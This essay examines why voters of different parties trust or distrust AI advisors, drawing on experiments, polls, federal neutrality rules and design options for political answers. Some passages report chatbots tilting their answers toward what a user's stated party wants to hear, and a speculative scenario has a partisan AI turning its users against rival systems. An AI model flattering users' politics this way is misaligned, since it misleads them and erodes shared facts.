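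Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tracks trust in an AI system through a series of unwelcome political verdicts. The closest test of trust after disagreement is *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The chatbot spoke as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Afterwards, trust in AI was highest among people whose chatbot had belonged to their own party and agreed with them.

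People trusted AI less after an opposing-party chatbot agreed with them than after one disagreed, so disagreement can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues' participants also thought a chatbot represented its party less accurately when it took an unexpected position. They may have trusted AI less because it imitated a Republican or a Democrat badly. The analysis was exploratory, and a chatbot playing a partisan for a few minutes is a poor stand-in for an advisor that claims to be neutral.

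Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, followed people through several verdicts, but on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants discussed five questions with an AI assistant. On the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers used the fifth to measure how much participants still relied on it. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each question, participants followed a consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the assistant's record made no reliable difference.

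People seldom get such feedback on policy verdicts, so Jones and colleagues' results suggest that a bad AI advisor could keep its users' trust for a long time, and that a good one would get little credit for being right. But their participants had no party position to defend. On a political question, people may judge the advisor by what they already believe, as Ray does.

Longer experiments have measured other outcomes. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) tested whether 67 people who discussed news items with a chatbot in sessions spread over four weeks got better at spotting false news by themselves. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 registered voters used a custom chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began. Their average trust in it rose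 from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5 during that time, so ordinary use may build some trust before any dispute begins.

For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots subtly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. It seldom did, and 40% of these participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the economy. The hidden arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Because the arguments were meant to go unnoticed, the design suits a study of covert influence but can show little about how people react to open disagreement.

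A direct test would give Democrats and Republicans a new AI advisor and have them ask it factual policy questions every week. The researchers would pick questions with well-established answers and randomly vary how many of those answers were unwelcome to each participant. Some people would get the same verdicts from a human arbiter, to test whether AI loses trust more slowly. Halfway through, a random half of each group could read a real politician's attack on the source. The main outcomes would be whether people kept relying on the advisor's answers without checking them, and whether they still wanted legislators to use it. Velez and colleagues kept more than 2,500 people in their study to the end, so an experiment of this length is feasible.

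## Owners, governments and partisan sorting among AI systems

Researchers can assign people an AI advisor at random, but outside experiments people choose their own, and who owns it may influence their choice. Elon Musk's name was enough to divide reactions to Grok's fact-checks by party. But few chief executives are as well known for their politics as Musk, and voters may not connect ChatGPT or Claude with a party.

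### The companies' visible politics

After the 2024 election, several technology companies moved closer to Donald Trump. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Apple's Tim Cook gave Trump a plaque set in a 24-karat gold base and that Amazon announced a $40 million licensing fee for a documentary about Melania Trump. In September 2026, the White House announced an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

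Campaign money also links AI companies to politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. The donation became a main grievance of QuitGPT, a boycott that urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions in early 2026. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates from both parties who want to regulate AI. The boycott shows that some users care who profits from a chatbot, but people who join boycotts are probably much more political than the average user.

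The most public dispute was over the military's use of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

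The courts have not settled the matter. In August, a federal judge ruled that the designation was unlawful. In September, a D.C. Circuit panel voted 2–1 to uphold a separate exclusion under a different law (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case.

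The two sides were arguing about what the military could do with Claude, not about whether its answers were slanted. But Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* quotes Hegseth as saying that his department's AI "will not be woke". The episode is a useful test of the effect of elite cues because Republican leaders attacked an AI company in partisan terms without any new verdict to provoke them.

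### Party views of AI companies

A few months after the order to federal agencies, the Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations found a gap of only 1 point between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of Anthropic. This suggests that elite cues were not powerful here, since powerful cues should have turned Republicans against the company. Anthropic ranked 15th among the 100 most visible brands in America, while OpenAI ranked 68th (Axios, 2026).

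This is some evidence against a strong effect, but the poll did not include Anthropic before 2026, so we can't tell whether the company's partisan gap was different before the dispute. Republicans might have rated Anthropic higher without the attack. Many people may also have missed the dispute or not known who makes Claude. Caltech researchers found significant partisan gaps in awareness of AI companies, but not of older companies such as Google and Apple. They also found that the share of people who had heard of Anthropic was about 12 points higher among men than women.

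The partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation score grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026, with Republicans rating the company higher in both years. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. John Gerzema, who runs The Harris Poll, said that his polling had placed big technology companies further to the left for a decade, and that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had now shifted to the right.

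Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives figures for the industry as a whole. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence in companies and in the government.

| Little or no confidence in | Party | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
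| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |

The party with more confidence in the government became the one with less, as happened with federal agencies in general when the presidency changed hands. The election did not change who runs the companies, yet the partisan gap in confidence in them grew from 1 point to 12. Overall distrust of the companies stayed at 59%, so the wider gap does not show in the total.

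Democrats may have come to see AI companies as allies of the Republicans. In a January 2026 poll by Morning Consult and an advocacy group, the Tech Oversight Project, 49% of registered voters said that Trump's AI policies served a pro-Big Tech agenda (Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties*, 2026). Fear for their jobs is another possible reason for Democrats to dislike OpenAI, whoever is president. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans.

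So far, the partisan split over AI companies has barely extended to their products. In polls, the parties differed by 5 points or less in how much they trusted chatbots for political information, and some of these polls were taken after the parties' views of the companies had diverged. People may judge a chatbot mostly by their own experience of it, or they may not have thought about who owns it.

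### The federal test of neutrality

Governments can also give an AI system a political reputation, by deciding which systems count as neutral. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), that tells agencies to buy only large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
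- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers to favor "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The exception at the end makes the second principle partly a disclosure rule. Vendors can meet its transparency requirement by revealing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions its developer gives it) or similar documents. A chatbot that openly declares a political lean could arguably qualify.

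In December 2025, the White House budget office turned the principles into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025). Every vendor must supply a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and what its risks are, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies may ask for more, including system prompts, results from political bias tests, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract and, under the order, must pay for the removal of its system. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

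Agencies have since weakened some of this. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, proposed a contract clause in June 2026. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* explains that the draft let the government test a model unannounced, without disclosing the benchmarks in advance. Contractors objected, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports a trade coalition's argument that companies offering other developers' models cannot guarantee that those models are neutral.

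The version of the GSA clause that became mandatory in October dropped the ban on partisan judgments and requires only "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. A day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates and told them compliance with the White House rules was mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

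There is a reasonable case for the rules, since the government is a customer and can insist on accurate tools. Apart from the reference to DEI, the principles would suit a budget office. The order's complaints also have some basis. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Pope, when users asked for images, and in one study readers from both parties saw a left lean in most chatbots. Andrew Hall, who helped run the study, calls the memorandum "a reasonable start" in an article for Forum AI, a chatbot evaluation company he advises. He also argues that government should not rule on specific answers.

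Critics worry about who will interpret the principles. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI, although how far either affects hiring or policing is partly an empirical question. The memorandum's wording of the principle omits DEI, and a Democratic administration could keep that wording but apply it to dogmas on the right. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that an administration could still read the GSA clause broadly to advance its political agenda. He thinks the final version leaves less room for this than the drafts did.

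Enforcement has not reassured the critics. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, points out that vendors evaluate their own models and that agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable. Her organization and others had complained to the budget office that Grok was not neutral, citing its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is a party to that dispute, but the contrast with Anthropic is still awkward for the administration, which excluded Claude under supply-chain laws without needing a neutrality test.

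Even a chatbot that passes the test may gain little trust from the opposition. Lena, the left-leaning voter from the earlier example, thinks a chatbot has a 0.8 chance of being honest, a 0.1 chance of leaning left and a 0.1 chance of leaning right. A Republican administration then certifies it as neutral. Lena suspects that right-leaning chatbots pass the test 90% of the time and left-leaning ones 20%. She thinks honest ones pass only half the time, because some accurate answers contradict the administration.

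- Honest: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
- Leans left: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02
- Leans right: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

After dividing by the total of 0.51, she puts the probability that the chatbot is honest at 0.78 and the probability that it leans right at 0.18. The certificate has slightly lowered her trust and nearly doubled her suspicion of a right-wing slant. If she believed that honest chatbots passed 90% of the time and chatbots slanted either way passed only 20% of the time, the same certificate would have raised her trust to 0.95. These numbers are invented, but Democrats did trust the same scientific case less when it came from Trump's EPA than when it came from Biden's.

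### Grok's users and Perplexity's users

The best evidence that people sort themselves among AI systems by party comes from requests for fact-checks on X. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that "@grok is this true" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of people who asked Perplexity.

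Both systems are available on the same platform, so access can't easily explain the difference. But usage figures can mislead. Democrats use AI in 16% more of their work activities than Republicans do, but Bloom and Makridis found that the partisan gap in AI use disappears after adjusting for education, industry and occupation. Education could also explain part of the gap on X, if Perplexity attracts more educated users and those users tend to be Democrats. Users may also choose Perplexity mainly to avoid Musk's product.

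The systems' answers divided much less than their users did, since both systems more often rated Republicans' posts inaccurate. On posts that both systems rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated a claim true and the other rated it false, and in the remaining third they disagreed more mildly.

Ordinary errors could make two chatbots contradict each other on about one post in seven, even if neither has a political slant. Suppose each always answers "true" or "false" and makes independent mistakes on 7% of posts. They will contradict each other whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 2 × 0.07 × 0.93 = 13% of posts. Political slant would show up as a pattern in the contradictions, with Grok usually taking the Republican side, but we can't tell from the overall rate whether there was such a pattern.

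A comparison with human fact-checkers also suggests error more than politics as the source of disagreement. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's matched 57.7%, while two human fact-checkers agreed 64% of the time. When the researchers used versions of Grok meant for software developers, agreement with the fact-checkers rose to about the human level. If Musk's politics had shaped Grok's verdicts, Grok should have agreed with the fact-checkers much less often than Perplexity did.

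Sorting may still do harm if these systems displace an arbiter that both parties share. Indicator describes a study in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou compared activity on Community Notes with projected activity without Grok. Requests for notes, notes written and ratings of notes all fell below the projection in the three months after Grok's launch. Something else could have caused the fall, but if Grok did, users were replacing corrections that needed cross-party approval with answers from a company with one well-known owner.

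### Chatbots built for one side

Some companies have tried to build chatbots with conservative politics. In the fall of 2025, Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots, including Arya, from Gab, and Truth Search, from Trump's platform Truth Social. They asked each question three times in fresh conversations and used the most common answer.

Arya came out as the most conservative. One quiz placed it in the group furthest to the right, and when asked to rate the parties from 0 to 100, it gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70. It also answered 42.5% of the questions inconsistently and sometimes jumbled the letters of its replies. The Washington Post's later test seems to contradict the conservative result, since Arya made far more left-leaning arguments than right-leaning ones. The two tests may have used different versions of Arya. It may also be easier to change a chatbot's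 quiz answers than the arguments it gives when it explains an issue.

Truth Social's Truth Search cited only a handful of outlets, nearly all of them conservative, and often on unrelated subjects. Despite its conservative label and sources, it scored left of center on both quizzes, probably because it runs on Perplexity, the system that Democrats on X preferred.

Grok shows how much an owner can change a chatbot's political answers. In July 2025, a user asked it to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it by morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. The New York Times compared Grok's May and July versions and found that its answers had moved right on more than half of a set of political questions. Yet one of the Brookings quizzes classified it as an "establishment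 liberal". Brookings found no evidence that the other mainstream chatbots had become more conservative to suit the new administration.

### Rival advisors that diverge or converge

A piece of speculative fiction set in 2028 describes an extreme case of partisan sorting. Trump's movement has its own AI system, the far left has another and people in the middle use a third. A fourth system is the most accurate, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and the public resents its controversial conclusions. The system built for Trump's supporters becomes very good at making them distrust the fourth. Once each system has its own followers, the rivals compete for uncommitted people, who are much easier to win over. Eventually almost everyone trusts only their own system, so evidence of which is most accurate changes few minds.

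Partisan sorting among AI systems would require people to choose systems by party, the systems to disagree about facts, and each system to persuade its users not to trust its rivals. The data from X support the first condition but give little support to the second, since Grok's and Perplexity's verdicts had a similar partisan pattern. Current systems show little sign of the third, though a company that earns money from loyal users has an obvious motive to encourage such distrust.

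Commercial pressure also discourages partisanship. A company that sells the same model to programmers, hospitals and government agencies loses money if it makes the model less accurate to please one party. Popular brands tend to avoid taking sides. Among the ten highest-rated companies in the Harris poll, the average gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings was only 2.3 points, according to Axios (2026). That is a correlation, and a small company such as Gab can survive on customers from one side. But building a frontier model costs so much that most partisan chatbots will probably keep relying on another company's model, as Truth Search does.

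The more likely outcome in the next few years is therefore rival brands whose answers mostly agree on checkable facts, such as last year's deficit, and differ more on values, sources and emphasis. The level of disagreement on forecasts would fall between the two, because a partisan developer can choose optimistic assumptions without stating anything false.

Agreement between rival brands could even persuade people whom a neutral arbiter can't. Suppose Ray, the right-leaning voter, knows who owns Grok and so thinks it has a 50% chance of being honest, a 45% chance of leaning right and a 5% chance of leaning left. He also thinks a tax cut has only a 20% chance of adding to the deficit. If Grok tells him it will, his estimate rises to 49%, close to the 53% it reached when an arbiter he trusted much more said the same. His belief that Grok is honest also rises, from 50% to 59%, because a right-leaning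 chatbot would rarely say this.

The benefit does not last if the verdicts keep going against him. Ray's trust in Grok falls to 0.43 after a second unfavorable verdict, on a different question, and to 0.19 after a third, because he begins to suspect that it leans left despite its owner. At that point he might switch to a chatbot such as Arya. If enough Republicans did the same, xAI would have a commercial reason to change Grok's answers on questions of fact, and rival advisors that had agreed could begin to give different answers.

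## What the advisor says: design choices in its answers

Suppose a voter asks an AI advisor whether Congress should raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. The advisor could say no, because the increase would eliminate 1.3 million jobs. That figure was the CBO's central estimate in 2019 for an increase phased in by 2025. But the answer also depends on a judgment that those jobs matter more than higher pay for the workers who keep theirs. A voter who rejects that judgment may well doubt the figure too.

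### Separating estimates from values

In the same report, the CBO expected the increase to raise pay for 17 million workers and reduce the number of people in poverty by 1.3 million. A more careful answer would begin with these figures and the job losses. The advisor would then explain that weighing them against each other is a matter of values, and leave that to the voter. The CBO also reports effects without ever recommending a policy.

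*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on LessWrong, argues that separating facts from values works better than presenting "both sides". An advisor that gives two sides on everything has to treat a factual error as one more viewpoint. Separating facts from values lets it be firm about the facts and leave the values open. Much political disagreement would still remain. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 54% of Americans blamed the country's divisions mainly on different beliefs about how to solve its problems, and 43% on reliance on different facts.

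Oregon has used a similar format for ballot measures. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, a panel of ordinary voters studies a measure and reports to the electorate. *Designing a personal voting guide* cites evidence that the panel works as a trusted source, and proposes an online version that would produce key findings and arguments for and against. But voters may trust the panel because of who sits on it. If so, an AI system would not gain the same trust by copying the format.

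The separation is never complete, because someone has to choose which effects to report. An advisor that mentioned jobs but not poverty would favor one side without making a false statement.

A single number can also mislead. The CBO estimated a two-thirds chance that the job losses would be between about zero and 3.7 million. Lena, the left-leaning voter from the earlier example, expects almost no losses, so she has less reason to suspect bias in an answer that gives the whole range, which has her view at one end. A range is also harder to discredit later than a single number that turns out wrong, as the CBO's projections for Obamacare's exchanges did. But each party can quote whichever end of the range it likes.

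### Each side's best case

A developer can make a chatbot's political answers more neutral without retraining it, by changing its standing instructions. When Westwood, Grimmer and Hall told models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and readers saw less slant in them. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models, although people who express interest in a survey may not follow through. The questions were mostly about values. On a factual question, such as one about job losses, the same instruction might make the answer vaguer without making it fairer.

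Hall sets a harder standard in *AI's Political Architecture*, where he says models should pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a position so well that its supporters would think one of their own had written the description. On the minimum wage, a model would need to give the supporters' argument that large employers can hold pay below what workers are worth to them, so a higher minimum need not eliminate many jobs. It would also need to give the opponents' argument that $15 is a much bigger increase in rural Mississippi than in Seattle, and that the least experienced workers would lose their jobs first. If the advisor gave a weak version of either argument, that side would have good reason to call it biased.

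People say they want answers that offer more than one viewpoint. In the AP-NORC poll, 63% said this was extremely or very important to whether they considered information factual, while only 21% said the same about agreeing with the information.

But balance misleads when the evidence strongly favors one side. In 2024, Gemini failed to say whether Hitler had done more harm than Elon Musk's memes, an absurd mistake that Google quickly fixed. An early version of Claude made a mistake that matters more for an election. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that the model called allegations of voter fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" without mentioning that several official reviews had upheld the outcome.

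A rule that requires balance can also lead people to avoid a subject altogether. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to Hall, many people believe that it led stations to avoid such issues.

Economists disagree about how many jobs would be lost if the minimum wage rose to $15, but they agree that many low-paid workers would get a raise. An accurate answer has to present more than one view only on the first point. Hall wants models to distinguish contested questions from settled ones, but he admits that deciding when the evidence is settled is enormously difficult. Whatever threshold developers choose, they have to apply it equally to both parties' favorite claims. If an advisor called the evidence "complex" only when a plain answer would annoy Republicans, Democrats would be right to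 distrust it.

### Sources and method

Americans care even more about method than balance. In AP-NORC's poll, 71% said an explanation of how information was gathered was extremely or very important to whether they considered it factual. In an answer about the minimum wage, an advisor could name the CBO report and its date, and explain that the estimate draws on studies of past increases. It could add that critics dispute the CBO's choice of studies for its minimum wage estimates. Someone who dislikes the estimate could then dispute a specific assumption without rejecting the advisor altogether.

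The largest test of a source-grounded advisor took place during the 2024 election. Researchers built a chatbot that answered using data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American elections. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes their experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. People who used the chatbot rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased. Compared with people who used their preferred source of election information, they also reported a stronger intention to vote and less animosity toward the other party, and they chose candidates who better fit their policy preferences.

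These results are promising, but they don't show that people trusted the guide because of its sourcing. The comparison group did not use the same chatbot without Ballotpedia, so people may have just liked having a chatbot to ask. Stanford Impact Labs also reports the ratings for all users together, which could hide a partisan gap. No politician had attacked the guide, so the results don't show whether trust would survive an attack. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) also reports that many adults in a national survey were open to getting voter information from AI, but worries about accuracy and bias persisted.

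A second trial, *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher, 2025), kept the source constant and varied the format. It randomly assigned California voters either the state's official voter guide or a chatbot that answered from it. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions about the ballot measures better and were less overconfident. So a chatbot can help people understand a source they could have read themselves.

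A citation will do little for readers who already distrust its source, as some Republicans distrust the CBO.

The sources a system can access may also slant its answers without anyone intending it. Shorenstein APARC, a Stanford center for research on Asia, describes an experiment in which Hall and Sho Miyazaki asked five AI models which party to support in a Japanese election. The models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-leaning positions to the Japanese Communist Party, and the researchers attribute this to the information the models could access. Listing the sources might have alerted users to the slant, but would not have removed it.

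*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) warns that campaigners could exploit this weakness by flooding the web with material before a referendum so that AI systems cite it. It recommends that operators audit the sources their systems cite and show users where answers come from. An approved list of sources would keep out most planted material, but it would cover fewer subjects and give a lot of power to whoever drew it up.

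### Declining to recommend

An advisor can answer every factual question about the minimum wage and still decline to say whether Congress should raise it. Users will often press for more. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in the Los Angeles mayoral primary and asked Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. Taylor had supplied the goal and Claude gave only tactical advice, but a Republican who read the exchange would still see a chatbot helping to defeat his candidate.

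Recommendations seem to sway people more than information does. BallotBot had no clear effect on which way people voted. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025) found that a chatbot could teach people where parties stood without changing their opinions of those parties. But Germann, Cioroianu and colleagues found that in Britain's 2024 election, tools that tell users which party best matches their views shifted users' preferences toward that party. The comparison is rough because the tools and elections differed, but it suggests that politicians would have more reason to attack an advisor that makes recommendations than one that only gives information.

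Refusing to discuss politics at all would be safer for the company but worse for many users. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British survey of 2,499 people in which as many as 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had sought political information from AI in the week before the 2024 election. The study also found that people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from their own internet searches. This implies that users who switched to a search engine would lose little if chatbots refused, though those who turned to a partisan chatbot or a social media feed could lose a lot. In *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall doubts that refusal would work in practice, because it is unhelpful and users dislike it.

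### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. An earlier version, covered in Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, barred models from steering users by selectively emphasizing or omitting viewpoints. The current version, which OpenAI published on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, keeps objectivity as a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

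Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly give balanced information on contested political questions and generally not volunteer its opinions on them, but should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. On the minimum wage, the difference should be small, since both companies' models should report the estimates, present both cases and leave the decision to the user.

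Both companies also test their models for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics and are worded with different political slants. Anthropic reports how even-handed its models are, whether they can present opposing perspectives, and how often they refuse.

Mowshowitz notes that the new version of OpenAI's guidance tells models to use what they know about a user, silently where possible. This is convenient when someone who has mentioned being a vegetarian asks for a recipe. But when someone who has mentioned belonging to a union asks about the minimum wage, it is much harder to distinguish using context from guessing what the user wants to hear.

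### Answers that depend on the user's politics

Current models change their political answers considerably when told which party a user supports. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel tested six models in April 2026 on the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats from Republicans. They measured whether each answer was closer to those of Democratic or Republican respondents. Some prompts began with the user claiming a political identity and asking for the model's view.

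| What the model knew about the user | Answers closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative identity lowered the share by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model, while the progressive one raised it by only 10 to 17. Part of this difference is arithmetic, since a share that starts at 75% can rise by at most 25 points. But the models also seemed to treat unidentified users as left-leaning. When asked which answer such a user wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a self-described progressive and 19% for a conservative.

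A model's description of what a user wants may not match what drives its answers. The opening sentence may also have worked partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative, which Törnberg and Schimmel accept as part of the explanation. And most of the questions asked for opinions, so the study can't show that a model would give Republicans a higher estimate of job losses. But with one of AlgorithmWatch's German prompts, a chatbot reversed its account of the evidence when the politician's party changed.

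A company that trains a model to please its users may produce this behavior unintentionally. Hall cites an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that OpenAI soon withdrew the update. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that has more information than its user and is designed to be accurate and to satisfy the user. It tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe. Users who understand this can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice depends less on the facts. Users who don't understand it mistake the flattery for information and become more polarized.

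In Egorov and Sonin's model, the distortion does the most harm when people's factual beliefs conflict with their political preferences. For example, someone who supports a higher minimum wage but fears it will reduce employment could be talked out of a reasonable worry. Hearing that no jobs will be lost does less harm to a supporter who already believes it.

The example of Lena and Ray, the right-leaning voter, shows why an advisor of this kind could become popular with both parties. Suppose Ray thinks there is a 0.8 chance that a $15 minimum wage would cost more than a million jobs, and Lena thinks there is a 0.2 chance. As in the original example, both think the advisor has a 0.8 chance of being honest, a 0.1 chance of leaning left and a 0.1 chance of leaning right. The advisor tells Ray that the losses would exceed a million and tells Lena that they wouldn't.

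| | Ray | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the advisor is honest, before | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Belief that the advisor is honest, after | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Belief that losses would exceed a million, before | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Belief that losses would exceed a million, after | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Both now trust the advisor more, and a poll would find no partisan gap in trust, but their disagreement about jobs has grown from 60 points to 90. An advisor can bring the two sides closer only if it sometimes gives unwelcome answers. If it had told both that the losses would exceed a million, Lena's trust would have slipped to 0.68, but her belief would have risen to 0.53 and the disagreement would have shrunk to 42 points.

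The flattering advisor would also be useless in a negotiation. Two legislators bargaining over a smaller increase need an estimate that neither can easily dismiss, which is much of the reason Congress kept the CBO. If the advisor tells the Republican that two million jobs are at risk and the Democrat that almost none are, neither can use its figure to persuade the other. Once they compare answers, both will have good reason to stop believing the advisor.

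Some personalization would avoid this problem. An advisor could explain the same estimate to Ray through its effect on small businesses and to Lena through its effect on low-paid workers, or cite outlets that each of them trusts. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) gives some support for this. It describes a personalized chatbot that drew on ten news sources, split roughly equally among left, right and center. But even helpful tailoring may put people off if it happens without their knowledge. In polling described in *Voters are using AI to fact check*, only 26% of voters found it acceptable for campaigns to target people with personalized messages.

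Hall proposes to make the choice visible. He built a prototype that first gives every user a neutral answer and then offers a menu of openly ideological ones. Political groups could write or approve the versions that represent them, which would reduce the risk of caricature. The federal purchasing rules would allow such a menu, since they exempt partisan judgments that a user asks for. Hall has also warned, in comments to Stanford Graduate School of Business, that an AI chosen for its values might tell people only what they already believe.

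The menu would do less harm if it changed only the arguments and kept the estimates the same. Ray could ask for the conservative case on the minimum wage and Lena for the progressive one, and both would see the same estimate and range for job losses. A developer could test for this by asking a factual question three times, as a Republican, as a Democrat and with no stated party, then checking that the numbers match.

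## Who runs and checks the advisor: design choices in its institutions

A developer can test whether its chatbot gives Republicans and Democrats the same numbers, but a voter who distrusts the company has little reason to believe the results. To reassure that voter, someone else may have to run the advisor, check it or approve its answers. The table lists six ways to arrange this.

| Option | Main cause of distrust it addresses | Tried with AI? |
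|---|---|---|
| Nonpartisan public body | Control by the out-party | No |
| Bias audits | Source updating | Yes, by companies and outside researchers |
| Cross-party approval | Source updating | Partly, for AI-written notes on X |
| Public track records | Source updating | Early prototypes only |
| Agreement on a method in advance | Motivated reasoning | No |
| Several independent advisors | Control by the out-party or a partisan owner | In research, but not as a public service |

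Some of these options would also make party leaders' attacks on the advisor less convincing.

### A public body on the model of the CBO

Finnveden proposes a government agency, modeled on the CBO, that would be nonpartisan in practice as well as in name. It could either use AI to inform government decisions or openly review whether other agencies' AI systems are truth-seeking.

An agency that reviewed AI systems would probably be easier to keep bipartisan than one that used AI to estimate the effects of bills. The estimating agency would publish unwelcome findings as often as the CBO does. The reviewer's findings would mostly be about software, such as that one department's tax model understates revenue losses. But if the reviewer found that a chatbot the president liked was slanted, he would have the same reason to attack the reviewer as to attack a budget office.

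The reviewer's independence would depend on who could fire its director. Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in a day, whereas only Congress can remove the CBO's director. Current federal oversight of chatbots is closer to the bureau's exposure to the president. Agencies check vendors under White House rules. The Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president appoints, sought comments in July 2026 on a proposed policy statement about chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). A voter from the other party could reasonably doubt a certificate from the agencies or the commission.

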